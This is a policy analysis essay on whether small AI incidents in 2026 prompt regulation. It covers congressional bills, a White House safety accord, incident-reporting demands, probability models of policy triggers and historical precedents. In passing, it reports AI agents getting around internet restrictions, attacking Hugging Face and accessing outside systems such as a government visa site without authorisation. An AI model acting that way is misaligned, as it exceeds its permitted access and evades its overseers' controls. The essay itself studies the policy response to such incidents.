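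Sanders was also thinking about an election. When he introduced the ban, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Some people in industry and government were already calling for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The incidents may have persuaded Sanders and Casar to act in September, or brought their bills more attention, but the two lawmakers would probably have proposed something similar eventually.

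Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, urged her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of its agenda. But the bills were still in committee, and bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. To become law, the new bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

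Britain has a bill to ban superintelligence too, but the government's own *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI.

### The accord and what came after it

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump described the accord as a way for the firms to police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

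Tom's Hardware notes that the companies made these promises after news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused trouble on the internet. The incidents may have prompted the promises, but several of the companies' leaders had spent September talking about slowing down, so a meeting like this might have happened anyway.

On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The confirmation followed ten weeks of news about rogue agents, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have changed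 what the FTC asked the companies.

The government response with the clearest link to an incident came on 9 October, five days after Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. When Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other misuse of outside systems, the task force's leaders demanded that all developers immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. Their statement, issued the day of Anthropic's disclosure, cited that disclosure as the reason and said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional" (published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

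Officials thus made a demand sooner after twenty unprocessed visa applications than after the breaches of three organisations in the summer. One likely reason is that the applications involved a government website. Another is that a task force now existed with incident reporting among its priorities, so the same applications might have attracted little official attention in June.

However, the task force's leaders didn't say how they would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force planned a report on AI risk but didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, used the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, as MeriTalk reports. If officials were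 still considering mandatory reporting, the demand of 9 October probably hadn't created a legal duty.

On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The accord was still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in February.

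The companies also agreed to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what happened at Hugging Face and the State Department. This wording is better evidence of the incidents' influence on the response than the timing is, because a response driven only by fears of job losses or biological weapons would probably have emphasised something else.

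### How much did small incidents achieve?

On a hopeful reading, 2026 showed that AI incidents can change what companies and politicians do without killing anyone, contrary to the prediction that nothing would happen before an AI Chernobyl. One leading developer stopped much of its most advanced work after an agent got around its internet restrictions. An administration committed to light regulation told companies they had to report incidents, and within five months of the attack on Hugging Face it had set dates for outside audits.

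A less hopeful reading of the same facts is that the government required little. By early December, Congress hadn't passed the bills, the accord was voluntary and the reporting demand had no stated penalty. None of the responses was a government restriction on a model's first release, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The incidents mostly led companies to make promises they could later drop.

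The evidence for the hopeful reading is much stronger for companies than for governments. Developers could see the details of their own incidents and act without anyone's permission. In government, the incidents seem to have affected the timing and subject of voluntary measures, but the one binding restriction on a model had a different cause. These results are early. The task force could still recommend mandatory reporting, and the new Congress could take up the bills, so the less hopeful reading could look wrong by mid-2027.

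Judged against the eight proposed conditions for a successful warning shot, the Hugging Face attack did well on attribution and surprise but badly on being visceral. The main victim was a technology company that many people had never heard of, and most people's lives went on as before.

Measuring whether the incidents changed public opinion would require polls with the same questions before and after July. The November elections are a poor substitute. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026), voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, out of roughly 45 data-centre measures on ballots. But their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and a voter who opposed a data centre for those reasons might have no opinion about rogue agents.

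The Colonial Pipeline attack led to a binding reporting order within about three weeks. After OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, the White House took ten weeks to obtain a voluntary accord and another nine to set its first deadlines. The queues for petrol probably explain some of the difference, since they affected far more people than the Hugging Face attack did. But the Transportation Security Administration also already had powers over pipelines, whereas the AI task force was new and named no penalties. The June directive fits this explanation, because the government already had export controls and used them to cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models three days after their release, without waiting for an incident.

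## Does spreading the harm make a trigger less likely?

The incidents of 2026 did little known damage, and governments responded mostly with voluntary measures. If AI harm goes on arriving in small pieces, governments may never face the one event that makes them restrict it. In steps, the argument is:

1. AI will do its harm through many separate events.
2. Policy responds to the largest event and not to the sum.
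3. A discrete trigger is therefore less likely than if the same harm came all at once.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both earlier claims are true. Harm can come from many events even if some of them are large, and a thousand incidents of mixed sizes may include several that would alarm a government. The argument works only if nearly all the events are too small to provoke a response.

### From large events to triggers

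In the severity model, an average of λt × P(X > T) events exceed a threshold T in t years. Let a be the chance that people attribute such an event to AI, and r the chance that a government or company then restricts AI because of it. Multiplying the average by a and r gives the average number of triggers, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−λt × P(X > T) × a × r).

Nobody has measured a or r. If a is 0.5 and r is 0.3, about one large event in seven becomes a trigger. The table uses these illustrative values to show the chance of at least one trigger in ten years for each of the three invented cases, which all average $10 billion of harm a year.

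| Smallest event that can provoke a response | A: many small incidents | B: mixed sizes | C: rare $100bn disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 49% | almost 100% | 14% |
| $1 billion | about 0 | 60% | 14% |
| $10 billion | about 0 | 3% | 14% |
| $100 billion | about 0 | 0.1% | 14% |

In Case B, a decade has an average of 6.1 events of at least $1 billion. If 15% of them become triggers, a decade averages 0.91 triggers and has a 60% chance of at least one. Case C averages one disaster a decade, so the same 15% rate gives 0.15 triggers and a 14% chance. With a $1 billion threshold, spreading the harm therefore makes a trigger about four times as likely, because there are more events that could prompt a reaction. Even if every disaster in Case C led to a restriction, the chance of a trigger within ten years would be only 63%, because more than a third of decades would have no disaster.

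The ranking reverses if only a $100 billion event is large enough to be a trigger. Using the same a and r for events of every size also understates Case C's chance of a trigger, because an enormous disaster is harder to ignore. If attribution (a) is 0.9 and response (r) is 0.8, that chance rises to 51%.

The pessimistic argument is right about Case A when the threshold is $1 billion, but thresholds can be much lower. Twenty unprocessed visa applications led the White House to demand incident reports from every developer. However, a small event will probably produce a small response, and the White House stated no penalty for failing to comply.

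If people get so used to $1 billion incidents that it takes a $10 billion one to provoke them, the chance of a trigger in Case B falls from 60% to about 3%, while Case C doesn't change. Repetition could also make a trigger more likely, since research on disasters suggests that opportunities for change often come after people have built up experience of a problem. If that experience doubled r to 0.6, the chance in Case B would rise from 60% to 84%.

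Like the basic loss model of Carpenter and colleagues, all these figures assume that each large event has a 15% chance of leading to a restriction, whatever happened after the last one. That is doubtful, because the same politicians and lobbyists will often be there next time. At the other extreme, there might be a 15% chance that a government would respond to any large AI event and an 85% chance that it would respond to none. The ten-year chance of a trigger would then be 15% in Case B and 9% in Case C. Case B would keep only a small part of its lead, because a government that ignored one event would also ignore the next five.

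### Slow harms that changed the law

Several hazards have killed huge numbers of people a few at a time, so they are a good test of the claim that policy responds only to the largest event.

In 1950, British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1964, after reviewing more than 7,000 scientific articles, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Its report was front-page news. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1970.

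Asbestos took much longer. British factory inspectors reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. The government made rules about dust the next year, but it didn't ban blue and brown asbestos until 1985, or white asbestos until 1999. It acted faster after a 1982 television documentary showed viewers one of the thousands of victims, Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of a cancer that asbestos causes.

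Cars had killed more than a million Americans by the early 1950s, yet Congress didn't order federal safety standards for them until 1966. By then Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had blamed manufacturers' car designs, and General Motors had admitted hiring private detectives to investigate him, a scandal in which nobody was injured. The company's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March, and the law passed in September.

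Action on ozone comes closest to a case without a trigger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, although no damage was visible yet. Countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which became known as the "ozone hole". In 1987 countries agreed to cut CFCs. The hole probably made those talks more urgent, although scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs caused it.

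So policy can respond to the total of many small harms, but usually somebody has to add them up and publish the total, or one victim or scandal has to represent them. In three of these cases, an identifiable event that did almost none of the harm helped set the date of a law, which is evidence against the claim that only the largest event counts. But most of these responses were slow. The American ban on CFC sprays came four years after the chemists' warning, but the law on cigarette packets came 15 years after the 1950 studies, the first British asbestos ban 55 years after the inspectors' report, and federal car standards 67 years after the first recorded American death in a car accident, while AI abilities now change noticeably within months. Governments also did eventually restrict all these hazards, so the cases can't show how often slow harm gets no response.

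### The data-centre votes

A faster example comes from the American elections of November 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, with voters favouring limits in 40. Landes gave slightly different totals. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them.

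No accident preceded these votes. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohioans complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. Mills writes that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI".

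Even so, the opposition often had a local focus. One organiser in Trenton, Ohio, started his group after companies proposed two projects near his home. A planning application gives a town something definite to vote on, unlike a slow loss of jobs or trust. The new limits apply to buildings, not AI models, and WVXU expects most projects that already have permits to go ahead.

It is hard to tell how much these voters cared about AI itself. A Republican pollster found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both can be true if few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI but many had it in mind. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in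 Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning requirements. The votes are good evidence that diffuse harm can produce binding rules within a few years, but weak evidence that it will produce rules on dangerous models.

### The case that no disaster is needed

Some people who want to stop the most dangerous AI development think waiting for a warning shot is grim and unnecessary. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly in 2026. Job losses could create the will to act without any AI system going out of control. The public already gets angry about many things that matter far less than AI. Most people who seem indifferent haven't been paying attention, so an open letter or a nearly harmless incident might be enough to change their minds.

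Opinion polls give this some support. In September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But even an opinion held by a large majority can take years to become law, and members of Congress still haven't agreed on what a law should include or whether federal rules should override those of the states.

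The most original part of the case is that advanced AI might kill political leaders along with everyone else, possibly without a smaller disaster first. An oil spill rarely threatens the politicians who regulate oil, so they can wait for one before acting. If leaders come to believe that AI does threaten them, they may treat it more like a possible war with a rival power than like an industrial hazard. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

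The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Governments that foresaw the power of the bomb raced to build it, and the disarmament talks of 1946 failed. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Leaders who fear for their own lives may therefore have good reason to restrain a technology only once they trust their rivals to do the same.

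Critics reply that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, and change after a visceral experience rather than a prediction. Politicians may never feel that they are in danger, even if they could work it out. One critic adds that the experience doesn't have to be real, and suggests detailed scenarios, films or even video games. One precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He signed a major arms-control treaty four years later, though he had many other reasons to do so.

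This reply is persuasive about what moves the public, but less so about what moves officials and executives, who can see evidence that the public never sees. OpenAI, for example, stopped much of its most advanced work in September 2026 after an incident that most people would have found hard to follow.

### Laws drafted in advance

The obvious way to prepare for a large event is to draft a law that legislators could pass within days of it. A column in The Progressive calls for legislation "on the shelf" and for advance legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. The columnist, a university student who interviewed AI safety researchers, objects that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes but gives no government body the power to respond.

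Experts at a meeting in London in December 2025 discussed similar ideas, which appear in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. The ideas include emergency powers with a named leader and explicit thresholds for activating them, as well as "circuit breakers", which would halt an AI system when a measured risk passes a set level, much as stock exchanges stop trading during a crash. It also helps to decide on a response before panic or commercial pressure distorts the decision.

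However, whoever drafts the law has to guess what kind of event is coming. A power to switch off a rogue agent would be of little use after an AI-assisted pandemic. Governments could also abuse emergency powers, or invoke them over a minor incident. The Future Society reports that many organisations have response plans they have never tested and staff who no longer remember the training. Opponents can also call it "overreach" to take precautions against a disaster that hasn't happened.

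If harm is diffuse, the worst problem is that nothing would activate these powers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It describes this threshold as consistent with the most severe tier of China's disaster plan and with California's law. In Case A, AI could do $10 billion of harm every year without any single incident coming near that threshold.

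### Triggers tied to capability

Governments could instead agree to act when AI systems reach a measured level of ability, whether or not the systems have harmed anyone. The trigger would then not depend on how the harm is distributed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for security policy, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. It suggests reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

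Sarma and colleagues at RAND would treat employment differently. Governments can wait for observed job losses and falling wages before they adjust their policies for workers, but they need to build unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years earlier. If they started only after mass layoffs, people would be unprotected when they most needed help.

Some existing proposals use simpler measurements. The House superintelligence bill sets a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, which the head of a new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard. Many of the November ballot measures used a limit of 25 megawatts of electrical demand. Computing operations and megawatts are easy to count, but neither measures danger directly. Developers may find ways to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

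Tests of ability are more relevant but less reliable. Sarma and colleagues report that one popular test of expert knowledge became nearly useless for comparing the best models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts. GPT-4 also correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, so it may have seen some of the questions in training. Developers have a strong incentive to influence any score that could restrict their products, and they hold the best data on how much of their research is done by AI.

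Acting early also has drawbacks. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, restrictions might prevent useful defensive work, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't attempt because of them. These drawbacks are diffuse and delayed, so a government could underestimate them for the same reason it underestimates diffuse harm from AI. If any small chance of catastrophe justifies another precaution, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding precautions.

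### Triggers tied to cumulative harm

Current reporting rules are poorly suited to harm that adds up across many incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses ten cases, most of them real, to test criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It points out that California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but doesn't explain how to detect it.

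One remedy is to group incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. Gomez and colleagues would rate one such image 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but the whole set 4 or 5. That higher rating still takes some judgement. When they applied numerical definitions of severity, the set scored no higher than 3 in any category, because distress and loss of dignity don't fit the categories well.

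Grouping doesn't help much with harm that is always present. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm set off by any such harm would sound all the time. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and acting on unusual changes, as banks do when they monitor fraud. In Case A, the number of incidents would vary by only about 100 from its average of 10,000 a year, so a year with 10,500 would be a clear warning even though no single incident was remarkable.

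A rule based on change would never trigger a response to a steady $10 billion a year, so a government might also want a limit on the total. Case A would reach a $50 billion limit after almost exactly five years, while Case C would have only a 39% chance of reaching it by then. Under this kind of rule, spreading the harm makes a response more certain, contrary to the original argument.

The total is hard to measure. If victims start to report a larger share of incidents, the count rises even if AI is no more harmful. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from epidemiology to deal with this. It divides self-driving car incidents by the miles driven in California, where companies must report every collision. No such figure exists for deepfakes, so the paper estimates their use from the popularity of deepfake software on a website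 for programmers.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models aren't good enough on their own, and that a panel of experts should use them to declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". Such a declaration could itself become a trigger, as the Surgeon General's report did for smoking. The press already seems to want one. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage is also a reason for caution, because a careless declaration could cause a panic. Political pressure could also lead the panel to delay a necessary declaration.

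All of this depends on companies reporting what they know. Mandatory reporting is among the leading proposals in Congress, according to the Associated Press. But The Future Society warns that harsh penalties discourage disclosure, that mandatory schemes attract low-quality reports, and that voluntary schemes miss serious harm. As a compromise, it proposes making reports mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses and early warnings. Unless the rules also covered groups of small incidents, most of the harm in Case A would go unreported.

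An insurer pays the sum of its claims, so many small losses can give it a reason to charge careless AI developers more or refuse to cover them, even if the losses never make the news. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that regulation through insurance always struggles with diffuse harm and with harm that has no clear chain of causes, because it relies on courts to hold someone liable. A person who loses ten dollars to an AI scam is unlikely to sue the developer, so the developer's insurer would have no claim to pay.
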